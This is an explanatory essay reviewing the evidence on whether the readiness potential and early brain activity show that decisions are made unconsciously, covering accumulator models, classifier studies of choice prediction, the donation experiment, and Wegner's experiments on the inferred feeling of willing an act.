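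In 2016, Schmidt and colleagues proposed a late-decision account without an accumulator. The voltage over the motor areas drifts up and down in slow waves, and on their account people are somewhat more likely to move while it is drifting negative. Averaging the voltage before many movements would then pick out the negative drifts. The two accounts differ in mechanism, but in both the early RP makes a movement more likely without committing the person to it.

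### Does the build-up predict a movement?

Maria's hair grows for weeks before every haircut, so averaging its length over the weeks before each one would show a reliable build-up. That wouldn't mean she decides on each haircut when her hair starts to grow. To find out whether the length of her hair predicts a haircut, we would also have to look at days when she didn't have one. Most research on the RP hasn't made the equivalent comparison with times when people didn't move.

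Researchers at Chapman University in California recorded EEG from 15 people who watched a slideshow of nature photographs. Before each photograph, a word on the screen told participants whether they or the computer would change the picture. Participants changed it by pressing a button whenever they wanted to after about three seconds. The computer changed it after a delay picked from the participant's own recent waiting times. Both kinds of trial therefore lasted about equally long and ended with a change of picture that the participant expected, but only the trials with a button press ended with a movement. Each person completed between 350 and 1,400 trials.

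The researchers then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of trial apart from half a second of EEG. They repeated this every 20 ms along the trial, using only the EEG up to that moment. The classifier combined many simple rules about the voltages at 23 electrodes and the differences between them, so it could use almost any pattern that distinguished the trials.

The averaged voltage before button presses showed the usual slow ramp. If the ramp reflected an early commitment to move, the classifier should have recognised the button trials from about the time the ramp began. But the AUC stayed near 0.5, the level of guessing, until about 0.1 seconds before the press, and rose to 0.87 just after the press. The exact onsets depend on the method, but prediction began much later than the ramp with all three methods tested.

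| Method of finding the onset | Ramp begins before the press | Prediction begins before the press |
|---|---|---|
| By eye | 1.13 s | 0.44 s |
| 90% of the area under the curve | 0.77 s | 0.34 s |
| Statistical test at each moment | 0.53 s | 0.10 s |

Even the 0.44 seconds in the first row is misleading, because a few unusual participants produced most of the early rise. In the median participant, the AUC did not stay reliably above 0.5 until 0.02 seconds after the press. But in at least one person, prediction began about as early as the ramp did.

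Previous studies that reported much earlier prediction compared the EEG shortly before a movement with EEG from earlier in the same trial. When the Chapman researchers made this comparison with their own data, movements seemed to become predictable one to two seconds sooner. But an autocorrelated signal tends to move further from its starting level over time, so a classifier can tell late stretches from early ones even if nothing is building up. The researchers confirmed this with simulated noise that contained no early signal. The usual comparison still gave early "prediction", while a comparison between matched sets of trials stayed at chance. Researchers who use probes on language models have to guard against a similar error.

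*No evidence for modulation of the readiness potential by respiratory phase* (2026) describes a related mistake. Earlier work had linked the size of the RP to breathing, but both depend on when the movement starts. The link disappeared once the analysis accounted for this timing.

The classifier failed to predict the press early, but it worked very well around the time of the press and picked up slow changes when the researchers used the usual comparison. Two other methods, a neural network and a simple classifier that used only the slope of the voltage, also failed at early prediction. The same analysis failed too in three people who did a task closer to Libet's.

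These results don't fully rule out a faint early signal. With a signal as weak as the RP, the two kinds of trial might differ by only a tenth of a standard deviation on a single measurement, which would give an AUC of about 0.53. Combining measurements from many electrodes and moments should raise the AUC, but it is hard to say by how much. The classifier's early success with the usual comparison isn't evidence of an early signal, since that comparison gives good results even when there is no signal.

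The accumulator model doesn't strictly predict chance performance either. Shortly before a crossing, x is higher on average than at a random moment, so a classifier that could read x directly should do better than guessing. Noise in the recordings may explain part of the result on either account. Even so, the experiment undermines the main evidence for an early decision. Nobody could use the reliable ramp in the average to tell that a movement was coming, though the ramp had seemed to show that the brain was committed to moving.

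*Differential Effects of Self‐Initiated, Externally Triggered, and Passive Movements on Action‐Outcome Processing* (2025) offers similar evidence. The LRP, which is specific to one hand, differed between self-initiated and passive button presses only from about 200 ms before the press. Between 1,000 and 800 ms before the press, the ordinary RP was larger in both conditions than when people responded quickly to a signal. Expecting a press may be enough to produce an early build-up.

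### The point of no return

Another way to date the commitment is to find the point of no return. Schultze-Kraft and colleagues estimated in 2016 that it comes about 200 ms before the movement. They trained a computer to detect each person's RP as it developed and then turn on a stop signal. People could usually cancel the movement if the signal came more than 200 ms before the movement would have begun. The RP was already under way when the signal came on, so an RP does not make a movement inevitable.

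This 200 ms point of no return is compatible with the accumulator model, which puts the commitment slightly later, at about 150 ms before the button press. The 200 ms includes the time people need to notice the stop signal and react to it, so the brain process itself must have remained stoppable for some time after the signal appeared.

Defenders of an early decision can accept all this, because a decision that someone later reverses is still a decision. The brain might decide when the RP begins and remain able to change course until just before the movement. The stopping experiment rules out only an irrevocable early decision. But if the decision is reversible, Libet's result is less troubling, because something else can still determine whether the person moves.

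### How much of the work does the noise do?

Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, accept that the accumulator model may be right but think that many papers have overstated the evidence for it. Researchers have inferred the proposed fluctuations from how well the model fits waiting times and an averaged readiness potential, but nobody has measured them directly.

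Bogler and colleagues also object that descriptions of the model overstate the role of noise. They simulated 10,000 trials with the 2012 values and added up the contributions of the push and the noise until x crossed the threshold. On average, the push contributed 0.7, more than twice the threshold, and the leak removed the excess. The noise contributed 0 on average, and in many trials its net contribution was negative. Without the push, the model still produces a ramp shaped like an RP, but it gets the waiting times wrong. In the 2018 version, the push is strong enough to cause a movement by itself, because it would raise x to 0.1/0.6 = 0.167, above the threshold of 0.1256.

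They also found that 52.7% of the simulated movements happened within the first five seconds, while x was on average still rising. It is therefore wrong to picture brain activity as first rising close to the threshold and then staying there until random noise pushes it over.

These corrections are useful, but they don't imply that the decision comes any earlier. The push is the same in every trial, so it can't explain why someone moves after six seconds in one trial and nine in the next. In the model, only the noise explains this difference, as Bogler and colleagues agree. The push explains why people move within 20 seconds or so, which they had agreed to do before the trial started.

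The rival model they describe is a more serious challenge. In a linear ballistic accumulator, chance sets only the starting level of x and its rate of climb at the beginning of the trial. x then rises in a straight line until it reaches the threshold. Although the time of the movement therefore depends entirely on the start of the trial, Bogler and colleagues show that this model can also produce realistic waiting times and an RP. It also explains the click experiment, because x will be closer to the threshold in some trials than in others when the click comes.

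Bogler and colleagues call this an early-decision model, but the outcome of a process can be fixed before anyone has decided anything. Determinism would fix the outcome of every decision in advance without making the decision happen earlier. The model also gives no special role to the moment when the RP begins. If the model is correct, the timing of a movement need not depend on noise during the wait, but that would not support Libet's interpretation.

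Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, tried to test the models against each other. Their 24 participants, 20 of whom were in the main EEG analysis, pressed a key whenever they felt like it after about three seconds. If they heard a tone first, they had to hold still and say whether they had been preparing to move when it sounded. If the RP begins when the brain decides to move, and people can tell from then on that they are preparing, the RP before the tone should be larger when they answer yes. It was no larger, and the evidence favoured no difference by about 11 to 1.

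A clear RP appeared before tones that came too late for people to stop themselves. An earlier study had found an RP whenever people reported preparing to move, but its design could not separate out these too-late trials. When Gavenas and colleagues mixed them in with the "yes" trials, they got a similar result. *Neural mechanisms of awareness of action* (2026) also found no link with awareness in a sliding-block game. The negative build-up before a move was about as large whether or not people were aware of the move, although it was further back on the head than a normal RP.

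Gavenas and colleagues then simulated the experiment with several models. A noisy accumulator reproduced their results if people answered according to whether x rose or fell in the 200 ms after the tone. The ballistic accumulator and a model in which the RP begins with an unconscious decision did not. But this comparison assumes that people base their answers on the process behind the RP. If they base them on something else, all of the models fit. One possible candidate is brain activity at 12 to 20 cycles per second over the motor area, which was weaker before the tone when people said yes. The researchers also did not find the link between waiting time and the size of the RP that Schurger had reported in 2018. The experiment is good evidence that the early RP is not the feeling of preparing to move, but weaker evidence for the noisy accumulator.

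### The remaining case for an early decision

If the RP comes from fluctuations that go on all the time, similar build-ups should occur when nobody moves. Travers and colleagues looked for them in 2020, using the average RP as a template. They found many matches, but these were equally common whether or not the person was free to move. Events that had the right shape over time also tended to have the wrong distribution across the head. The team concluded that the matches were false alarms and that the real RP may be specific to self-initiated movement. In the 2021 review, Schurger and colleagues reply that any such search will mostly find noise, because the deflections behind the RP are much weaker than the noise. If so, the 2020 search could not have shown whether those deflections occur at other times.

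Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, measured how much the EEG varied from trial to trial. In some blocks, participants waiting for a target could choose to skip ahead; in others, they skipped only when instructed. The EEG became more uniform before both kinds of skip, but more so when people chose the moment themselves, as if a consistent process of preparation had begun. An accumulator could reproduce this only if the noise shrank before self-initiated actions. The 2021 review fairly points out that a drop in variability is no better evidence of a decision than the RP, but needing this extra assumption makes the accumulator model somewhat less appealing.

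The RP also depends on the movement a person is about to make. *Effects of Incremental Mechanical Load on Readiness Potential Amplitude During Voluntary Movement* (2026) reports that in 28 people who bent their elbows at times they chose, the RP was larger when they moved heavier loads. Random drift alone would not explain this unless heavier movements have a higher threshold. The simplest explanation is that at least part of the RP reflects preparation for a particular movement.

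But preparation can come before a decision. Maria might put on her coat while still wondering whether to go out. To show that the RP is a decision, researchers would need to detect it in single trials, find it before each movement at a roughly constant interval, and not at other times. EEG is probably too noisy for this. The Chapman researchers acknowledge that individual neurons might encode an early commitment that EEG can't detect, and recordings from inside the skull could reveal one. An early decision remains possible, but the RP gives little reason to believe in it.

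### Is crossing a threshold a decision, and whose?

Schurger and colleagues define the decision in the accumulator model as the threshold crossing, and they recommend reserving the word "decision" for this commitment rather than the fluctuations that precede it. This is a sensible convention, but a threshold crossing need not be a decision in the everyday sense. Crayfish show a similar build-up before they start walking. A sneeze also builds up until it can't be stopped, and people don't decide to sneeze. The crossing might be what happens in the brain when a volunteer settles whether to move now, but some volunteers may never have felt the uncertainty that Mele thinks a decision requires.

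A late crossing removes Libet's reason for thinking that awareness comes too late to matter, but it doesn't show that awareness has any effect. The model has no term for awareness, so x would cross the threshold at the same moment whether or not the person noticed.

If noise determines the moment, it may also seem odd to call the decision the person's own. Schurger and colleagues discuss this in the 2021 review. Some libertarians about free will hold that a free action must come from the agent, with nothing else causing the agent to act, and they are unlikely to accept noise as the source. Others might welcome noise if it is truly undetermined. The model can't show whether it is, because noise that is merely unpredictable would produce the same results.

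Compatibilists have an easier answer. If Maria can't choose between two novels and tosses a coin, the toss determines which one she reads, but she decided to settle it that way. Libet's volunteers had similarly agreed to flex their wrists at some arbitrary moment. *The performance of mind* (2026) stresses that before the RP began, they had already consciously decided to make the movement, and only its exact timing remained open. The push in the accumulator model could represent this earlier decision, and the noise would then determine the timing, which the volunteers had no reason to choose themselves.

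This answer works because nothing depended on when the participants moved. It would be much less reassuring if noise also settled choices people make for reasons, such as whether to accept a job. For those choices, a compatibilist would want the person's reasons, and how the person weighs them, to determine the outcome.

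## Do the brain findings extend to choices between options and choices that matter?

Libet's volunteers chose when to move but not what to do. Later researchers have looked for early brain activity that predicts which option a person will choose, and compared meaningless choices with choices that have consequences.

### Predicting which option people choose

Soon, Brass and colleagues (2008), in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which estimates brain activity from changes in blood oxygen. Participants watched a stream of letters that changed every half second. Whenever they felt the urge, they chose between a button under their left index finger and one under their right, and pressed it immediately. They also remembered which letter was showing when they consciously decided. On average they pressed about 22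 seconds into the trial, and they reported making 89% of their decisions in the last second before the press.

The researchers trained classifiers to predict left or right from the fine pattern of activity in small patches of the brain. In the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, the pattern predicted the choice seven seconds before the reported decision. Blood oxygen changes a few seconds after the brain activity that causes it, so the activity may have come up to ten seconds before the decision. A region further back, around the precuneus, also predicted the choice. Overall activity in these regions did not rise before the decision, and only the pattern differed between left and right.

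This result avoids two weaknesses of Libet's. People may be wrong by a few hundred milliseconds about when they decided, but they are very unlikely to be wrong by seven seconds. A general readiness to move also can't explain the signal, because it would be the same for left and right.

Bode and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger scanner in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* (2011) and got similar results. In *Predicting free choices for abstract intentions* (2013), Soon and colleagues replaced the buttons with mental arithmetic. Participants spontaneously decided whether to add or subtract numbers, and brain activity predicted their decision four seconds ahead, which preparing a particular finger movement can't explain. In *The Unconscious Formation of Motor and Abstract Intentions*, Soon (2017) puts the accuracy at about 60%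 across all three studies.

| Study | Choice | Earliest prediction before the reported decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon and colleagues, 2008 | Left or right button | 7 s (up to 10 s after allowing for the delay in blood oxygen) | about 60% |
| Bode and colleagues, 2011 | Left or right button | about 7.5 s | up to 57% |
| Soon and colleagues, 2013 | Add or subtract | 4 s | about 60% |

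In 2011, Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman measured brain activity more directly by recording single neurons in patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients did a version of Libet's task. From the activity of 256 neurons in the supplementary motor area, which helps prepare movements, the researchers could predict a decision to move with over 80% accuracy 0.7 seconds before the patient reported making it. According to Soon, some neurons may have begun to change their firing as much as nine seconds before. These predictions were much more accurate than those from fMRI, but they were about when patients would move, so the study does not extend Libet's result to choices between options.

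### What does 60% accuracy mean?

Someone who guesses between left and right is correct half the time, so a classifier with 60% accuracy makes 10 extra correct predictions in every 100. At least three different situations could produce this:

- The brain has settled the choice early in 20 trials out of 100, and the classifier recognises all of them. It guesses in the other 80 and gets 40 right, which makes 60 in total.
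- The brain leans slightly towards one hand in every trial, and the person ends up using that hand 60% of the time.
- The brain has settled the choice early in every trial, but the scanner gives only a blurred picture of it.

We can't tell from the accuracy alone which of these is true. We can't dismiss the third, because even in the motor cortex, a few seconds after the person had decided, the classifier was only about 75% accurate. But anyone who claims that the brain decided early has to rule out the second situation. Schurger, Roskies and Maoz argue in Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Should Set a High Bar for Evidence against Free Will* that a 60% prediction might reflect a tendency and not a firm decision, and that anything short of near-perfect accuracy may be ambiguous.

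An EEG experiment gives some reason to think that the early brain activity reflects a tendency rather than a settled choice. In *Exploring the neural correlates of spontaneity*, Jeay-Bizot, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2023) had people press a left or right button at a set time, choosing the button either in advance or at the last possible moment. A classifier could predict the planned choices about 600 ms before the press, but it could predict the last-moment choices only very close to the press. If the brain had settled on a hand several seconds earlier, the last-moment trials should have looked more like the planned ones. However, the results are preliminary, and EEG may not detect the frontopolar patterns that fMRI picks up. A second group decided whether to press at all, and the classifier could predict even their last-moment decisions about half a second ahead.

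It is also unclear whether the early fMRI signal was unconscious. *How Predictable are "Spontaneous Decisions" and "Hidden Intentions"?* (Lages and Jaworska, 2012) suggests that participants may have had changing intentions to press left or right while they waited, and reported a decision only when they settled on pressing. If so, they may have been aware of leaning towards one hand long before they reported a decision. In a control experiment by Soon and colleagues, participants were told when to choose between left and right, so they chose consciously. Frontopolar activity predicted the choice while they were making it. *Similar coding of freely chosen and externally cued intentions* (Wisniewski, Goschke and Haynes, 2016) also found that a network of frontal and parietal regions represented intentions similarly whether people chose them or followed a cue. So brain activity that predicts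 a choice is not in itself a sign that the choice was unconscious.

### Predicting a choice from the one before

People are bad at behaving randomly. Someone who has just pressed left twice may feel that they should press right next. Lages and Jaworska tested how well such habits alone would predict the choices in the button experiment. They had 20 students do the task without a scanner, pressing 32 times each, and trained a classifier to predict each press from the one before. One student changed hands at 25 of the 31 opportunities, and the classifier predicted that student's presses with 82% accuracy.

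Soon and colleagues had analysed only people who used both hands about equally often, which according to Lages and Jaworska meant excluding 24 of 36. When Lages and Jaworska applied the same rule, 12 of their 20 students remained, and the previous press predicted the next with 61.6% accuracy, about the same as predictions from the brain scans. With 19 of the 20 included, accuracy fell to 55.4%, not significantly better than guessing. They also repeated an earlier experiment in which people chose whether to add or subtract and held that choice in mind before carrying it out. In their repeat, the previous choice predicted the next with 64.1% accuracy.

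Lages and Jaworska worried that brain activity from one press might last into the next trial. A classifier could then pick up the previous choice and use it to predict the next one, without detecting any early decision. They did not claim to have refuted the fMRI studies.

Soon, Allefeld and colleagues (2014), in *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices*, tested this with their original data. They agreed that the previous choice predicted the next with 62 to 64% accuracy. But suppose the figure is 62% and the early scans contained information only about the previous choice. To predict the next choice 60% of the time, the classifier would have had to identify the previous one correctly about 92% of the time, because 0.92 × 0.62 + 0.08 × 0.38 ≈ 0.60. Even with motor cortex activity from just after a press, its accuracy was only about 75%. When they trained the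 classifier to identify the previous choice from the same early scans, it did no better than guessing.

This convincingly answers the worry about leftover activity, but Lages and Jaworska's finding still affects how we should interpret the 60%. If we can predict people's next press from their last one, that doesn't mean they had already decided on it. They have a habit that makes one hand somewhat more likely. Early brain activity that predicts the press about equally well might reflect only such a tendency, and Soon and colleagues themselves expect each choice to depend on the previous one in some way.

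### Why researchers studied meaningless choices

If Maria takes one of two identical tins of soup from a shelf, her choice is arbitrary because she has no reason to prefer either. If she chooses between two job offers, she has reasons, and the outcome matters to her. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues call the second kind of choice deliberate in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (2019). Rens et al. point out in *Proactive Choice Selection for Voluntary Decisions* (2017) that the button and arithmetic experiments, like Libet's, used choices with no consequences.

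The reason for this was that arbitrary choices look like the purest examples of free acts, if a completely free act is one that nothing outside the person determines, because the value of the options doesn't influence them. But philosophers who discuss free will are mostly interested in deliberate choices, and so are people who want to know whether someone deserves praise or blame. It would be odd to blame Maria for taking the left-hand tin. Applying Libet's result to her choice of job assumes that the brain makes both kinds of choice in the same way.

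### The donation experiment

Maoz and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing both kinds of choice in the same people. They recruited 20 people who were active in their communities and analysed data from 18. Participants first rated 50 non-profit organisations from 1 to 7 by how much they would like to support each with a $1,000 donation. In each trial of the main experiment, two causes appeared on screen, and participants pressed a key with the left or right index finger as soon as they had decided.

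In deliberate blocks, the chosen cause could receive $1,000. In arbitrary blocks, both causes could receive $500 whichever key the participant pressed. Half the pairs were easy, with ratings at least four points apart, and half were hard, with ratings one point apart. Occasional memory tests made sure participants read the names even when their choice made no difference.

| Type of choice | Average time to respond | Chose the cause they had rated higher |
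|---|---|---|
| Deliberate, easy | 2.13 s | 99% |
| Deliberate, hard | 2.52 s | 83% |
| Arbitrary, easy | 0.98 s | 54% |
| Arbitrary, hard | 1.00 s | 49% |

In blocks where the money depended on their choice, participants nearly always followed a strong preference and took longer when they liked the options about equally. They responded quickly and almost at random in the other blocks.

The stakes were real but lower than the dollar amounts suggest. One lottery picked a single trial per participant for a $20 donation, and a second picked one participant for the $1,000. If every trial had the same chance, any single choice had a 1 in 360 chance of directing $20 and a 1 in 7,200 chance of directing $1,000. Such a choice is much closer to an everyday decision than flexing a wrist is, but its stakes are still far lower than those of choosing a job.

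A clear readiness potential (RP) preceded arbitrary choices. In the last half second before deliberate choices, the voltage did not differ significantly from zero. Over the last second, the voltage fell almost seven times as steeply before arbitrary choices as before deliberate ones. The slope was significant in 14 of the 18 participants for arbitrary choices and in 5 for deliberate ones. The lateralized readiness potential (LRP), which is specific to one hand, did not differ between the two kinds of choice, so participants seem to have prepared the key press in much the same way for both.

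Maoz and colleagues did not detect an RP before deliberate choices, but their evidence that there was none is at most moderate. Their first analysis was inconclusive. After they changed the baseline period, the evidence favoured no RP by about 3 to 1. They also checked whether longer response times in deliberate trials explained the difference in the RP, by comparing each person's faster deliberate trials with their slower arbitrary ones. This cut the gap in response time to about a quarter of a second, but the difference in the RP remained.

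So the RP is at least much weaker before deliberate choices. This is a problem for the view that the RP is the brain's unconscious decision to act. Participants decided and pressed a key in both conditions, so on that view a similar RP should have appeared in both.

### A model with two sources of choice

Maoz and colleagues explained the result by extending Schurger's accumulator model. Their version has two pairs of accumulators, each with one accumulator for the cause the person rated higher and one for the cause they rated lower. The first accumulator to reach the threshold determines the choice.

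One pair responds mainly to the values of the options. For easy deliberate choices, its push is 0.23 towards the preferred cause and 0.06 towards the other, so the preferred cause almost always wins. The other pair is driven largely by noise and sits beneath the electrode that records the RP. For easy arbitrary choices, its two pushes are nearly equal, at 0.24 and 0.21, and its noise is almost three times the value pair's, so either cause can win.

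In an arbitrary choice, the noisy pair triggers the key press, so averaging backwards from the press produces an RP. In a deliberate choice, the value pair triggers the press. The noisy pair still runs but has no threshold, and its activity could be at any level when the person responds. Averaging that activity backwards from the press gives only a slight slope, similar to the one in the recordings.

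The model fits the response times and choices well, but this isn't strong evidence that the brain works this way. Maoz and colleagues built it to see whether an accumulator could fit their results. They assumed that noise has no threshold in deliberate choices, and they did not identify where the value pair is in the brain. They acknowledge that models in which something else triggers deliberate choices would produce the same result.

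### Objections to the donation experiment

The deliberate trials may have involved no real decision if participants already knew which cause they preferred, because its name could then have worked like a signal to press left or right. Maoz and colleagues reply that hard choices would then have been as fast and consistent as easy ones, and they weren't. The 50 causes also form 1,225 possible pairs, far too many to memorise.

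Participants made arbitrary choices in less than half the time they took to make deliberate ones. This is evidence against another explanation of the RP in arbitrary trials, that it reflects the extra mental effort of ignoring preferences or finding some way to break a tie, because extra effort should have slowed participants down.

The arbitrary trials also differed from Libet's task because participants responded as soon as they could after the causes appeared, usually within about a second, instead of waiting for an urge. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of choice about what to do, and we can't tell from it whether a meaningful choice about when to act would have an RP.

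The experiment also doesn't show that consciousness plays a larger role in deliberate choices than in arbitrary ones, as Maoz and colleagues acknowledge. They did not ask participants when they decided, partly because watching a clock changes the RP. Other unconscious activity must also come before deliberate choices, since every decision has prior causes. Their result means that Libet's supporters can't use the RP as evidence about deliberate choices, but it doesn't establish what role awareness plays in them.

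Nobody seems to have repeated the donation experiment, and other findings appear to conflict with it. *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes* (Fong, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 1998 and 2021 that found larger RPs before deliberate actions than before arbitrary ones. Judging by their titles, those studies were about producing a target force and planning when to act, so "deliberate" may not mean what it does in the donation experiment. Even so, a single experiment with 18 people is weak evidence that meaningful choices have no RP.

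### Free and forced choices

Fong and colleagues' own experiment, published in *Imaging Neuroscience*, compared free choices with forced ones. They recorded EEG from 49 adults who were collecting balloons for an imaginary party. In free trials, a balloon had two colours and the participant chose one. In forced trials, it had only one colour. Participants pressed the same key with the right hand as soon as they had decided and indicated the colour afterwards, so the build-up before the first press couldn't come from choosing between hands. Free choices took 1.10 seconds on average and forced ones 0.86 seconds.

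The researchers measured three signals before the key press:

- The centro-parietal positivity (CPP) is a positive voltage towards the back of the head. In experiments on perception, it grows as people gather evidence for a decision.
- Mu/beta activity, at 8 to 30 cycles per second over the motor area, weakens as the hand gets ready to move.
- The left-hemisphere readiness potential is a negative voltage over the motor area that controls the right hand.

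A signal that tracks an accumulating decision should build up more slowly when people take longer to decide, but reach the same level just before they respond. The CPP and mu/beta activity largely fit this pattern in both free and forced choices. The readiness potential also reached a similar level each time, but its slope did not reliably vary with how long people took. Fong and colleagues think it may reflect a late stage of preparing the hand rather than the decision. They found no reliable difference between free and forced choices in any of the three signals just before the press.

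These results suggest that a free choice builds up in much the same way as a response to the only available option. Fong and colleagues also describe a model by Brass, Furstenberg and Mele in which a single accumulator handles every choice and only its input changes. Noise dominates the input when there is no reason to prefer an option, and preferences or goals dominate it when there is. The results may seem to conflict with Maoz and colleagues' two mechanisms, but on either model, people's reasons help determine their meaningful choices.

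Little depended on the colours in the balloon experiment, so it doesn't directly compare arbitrary and meaningful choices. It also didn't measure when people became aware of deciding. But it raises another problem for the donation experiment. Fong and colleagues warn that the electrode usually used to measure the RP can also pick up the CPP. Because the CPP is positive and the RP negative, a stronger CPP before deliberate choices could have hidden part of an RP. Repeating the donation experiment with their method of separating the signals would test this.

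### Had the participants already decided?

All these participants had consciously agreed to the instructions before they made any of the choices. *The performance of mind* holds that Libet's volunteers had already decided to move, and that each wrist movement carried out that earlier decision. Similarly, if Maria decides at lunch to read a novel that evening, her brain may well begin preparing to pick it up before she notices, but we wouldn't say that her brain had decided to read without her.

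The objection works well against any claim that Libet's volunteers moved without having consciously decided to. The best reply comes from experiments in which participants agreed to press either a left or a right button, without settling in advance which one. The early activity differed according to the button they went on to choose, a point Soon and colleagues stress. Agreeing to take part can't explain why someone pressed left and not right, or added instead of subtracting.

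The reply shows that something was still undecided after participants agreed to the instructions, and that brain activity was related to the outcome before they reported deciding. It doesn't show that the activity determined the outcome, since 60% accuracy could reflect a mere tendency. Participants had also agreed to follow whatever urge came to them, so an unnoticed tendency was an acceptable way to pick a button. To extend the reply to choices that matter, researchers would need to use brain activity from before a person has consciously considered either option to predict, for example, which charity they will support. The prediction would also have to improve on one based on the person's known preferences. In the easy donation choices, participants' own earlier ratings predicted what they chose 99% of the time.

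## Is the feeling of having willed an act an inference made afterwards?

If conscious thought does not help cause our actions, we need another explanation for why we feel that it does. The psychologist Daniel Wegner argued that people infer that they willed an act from what they notice about their own thoughts and movements.

### Wegner's theory of apparent mental causation

Suppose Maria looks at a tree on a windless day, thinks that a certain branch is about to move, and sees it move. If this kept happening, she would begin to feel that she was moving the branch herself. Wegner and Wheatley, in *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), use this example to argue that people make the same inference about their own bodies. They think about what an arm will do, the arm does it, and they conclude that the thought caused the movement. Nahmias (2005) explains that the theory extends David Hume's account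 of how we perceive causes. Hume held that nobody sees one billiard ball cause another to move, and that we infer it because one event regularly follows the other.

According to Wegner and Wheatley, people feel that they willed an act when three conditions hold:

- **Priority:** the thought comes shortly before the act. Wegner and Wheatley suggest a limit of somewhere between 3 seconds, about the time it takes for the mind to wander, and 30 seconds, about as long as people can hold something in mind without rehearsing it.
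- **Consistency:** the thought fits the act. If Maria thought about the branch and a bird moved instead, she wouldn't feel responsible.
- **Exclusivity:** the thought has no visible rival. If she noticed a squirrel on the branch, she would put the movement down to the squirrel.

Wegner and Wheatley go beyond explaining the feeling and call it an error to believe that our conscious thoughts cause our actions. On their account, unconscious processes produce both the thought and the act, so the thought could come before the act every time without causing it, just as a barometer falls before a storm without causing it.

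The feeling of having willed an act could be an inference even if the intention did cause the act. If Maria hears footsteps upstairs and infers that her flatmate is home, she can still be right. She might likewise infer, correctly, that her intention made her pick up the novel. Wegner and Wheatley's diagram allows for links between the processes behind the thought and those behind the act. Their experiments mostly test whether the feeling is inferred, and showing that it is wouldn't show that intentions are inert.

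### The "I Spy" experiment

Wegner and Wheatley wanted to make people feel that they had willed something another person did. They tested 51 students, each paired with a confederate who posed as a second participant. The two sat facing each other with their fingertips on a small board mounted on a computer mouse. Together they moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about 50 small toys from the children's book *I Spy*.

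About every 30 seconds, participants heard ten seconds of music through headphones, their cue to stop the cursor at some point while it played. They also heard words, such as "swan", which they believed were a distraction that their partner could not hear. After each stop, they marked a point on a line from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop", and the researchers converted the mark to a score from 0 to 100.

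The confederate heard instructions instead of music. On most trials the instructions let the participant choose where to stop. On four trials the confederate steered the cursor to a particular toy and stopped it there. The participant heard the name of that toy 30, 5, or 1 seconds before the stop, or 1 second after it.

Participants gave the forced stops an average score of 52. The score was higher when they heard the word 1 or 5 seconds before the stop than when they heard it 30 seconds before or 1 second after, as the priority condition predicts. On the free trials, hearing a toy's name did not bring the cursor significantly closer to that toy, which Wegner and Wheatley took to mean that participants had probably not helped to make the forced stops.

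The evidence is weaker than the experiment's fame suggests. The confederate sometimes failed to reach the right toy in time, so each timing has usable scores from only 27 to 40 of the 51 participants, and just eight people had scores for all four. The effect of timing was statistically significant, but not by much.

It is also unclear what the scores measure. Participants said they had often searched the picture for the toy they had just heard named. Someone who was looking for the swan when the cursor stopped on it may really have intended to stop there, and been mistaken about who carried out the intention. Participants also had their fingers on the board throughout, so they may have felt, partly correctly, that they were contributing to a joint movement.

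In the free trials, where participants could stop wherever they liked, they gave themselves an average score of only 56, barely more than for the forced stops. The set-up made it hard for them to tell who was in control, so it made sense to rely on clues such as what they had just been thinking about.

### The "helping hands" experiments

A later set of experiments left less room for confusion. In *Vicarious Agency* (2004), Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman had participants stand in front of a mirror with their arms hidden under a smock. A helper stood behind each participant and reached forward through the sleeves, so that the helper's gloved hands appeared where the participant's hands would normally be. The helper followed recorded instructions such as "wave hello with your right hand". Some participants also heard the instructions, so they knew what the hands were about to do.

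Afterwards, participants rated how much control they had felt over the arms and how much they had felt they were willing the arms to move, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). The table shows the average ratings.

| What the participant heard | Experiment 1 (33 people) | Experiment 2 (137 people) | Experiment 3 (123 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.05 | 1.74 | 1.82 |
| The helper's instructions, at the same time | 3.00 | 2.46 | 2.02 |
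| The helper's instructions, 3 seconds early | | | 2.55 |
| The helper's instructions, 3 seconds late | | | 1.71 |
| Instructions that did not match the movements | | 1.77 | |

People gave higher ratings of control when they knew beforehand what the hands would do, but not when they heard about it afterwards. This fits the theory, although the ratings stayed near the bottom of the scale, and people felt only slightly more control over hands they knew were someone else's. The effect was smaller in the third experiment, where Wegner and colleagues found a significant difference only by combining all the groups that heard the instructions in time. One of these groups also made small matching movements under the smock, and it gave the highest ratings, at 2.87. The group that only heard the instructions, at the same time as the helper, gave ratings just 0.2 points higher than the group that heard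 nothing. With 21 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance.

The second experiment also measured rises in participants' skin conductance, a sign of arousal, when the helper snapped a rubber band against one wrist before and after the series of movements. All the groups reacted to the first snap, but only those who had heard matching instructions reacted as strongly to the second. This is hard to explain as an attempt to please the experimenter. However, people who reported more control did not react more strongly, so the reaction may have little to do with the feeling of control.

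### How well have the results held up?

Cioffi, Hackett and Moore (2020), in *Synchronous stimulation in the rubber hand illusion task…*, reproduced the helping-hands effect in 30 people and found it much larger than in the original study. Participants rated their control about 2.5 points higher on the same seven-point scale when the movements matched the instructions than when they didn't. One possible reason for the larger effect is that each person experienced both conditions, whereas Wegner and colleagues used separate groups. Being able to compare the conditions would make the contrast more vivid, but it could also make it easier to guess what the researchers expected.

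Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of I Spy, but there are related experiments. In 2004, Aarts, Custers and Wegner had people try to stop a square moving around a screen. The computer could also stop it. People felt more responsible for the result if the researchers had shown them the stopping position in advance. *Abnormalities in the experience of self-agency in schizophrenia* (2015) reports that people with schizophrenia did not draw this kind of inference from subtle cues, repeating an earlier finding. Later experiments with barely visible cues have had mixed results. In some, the cues changed how fast people responded but not how much control they reported.

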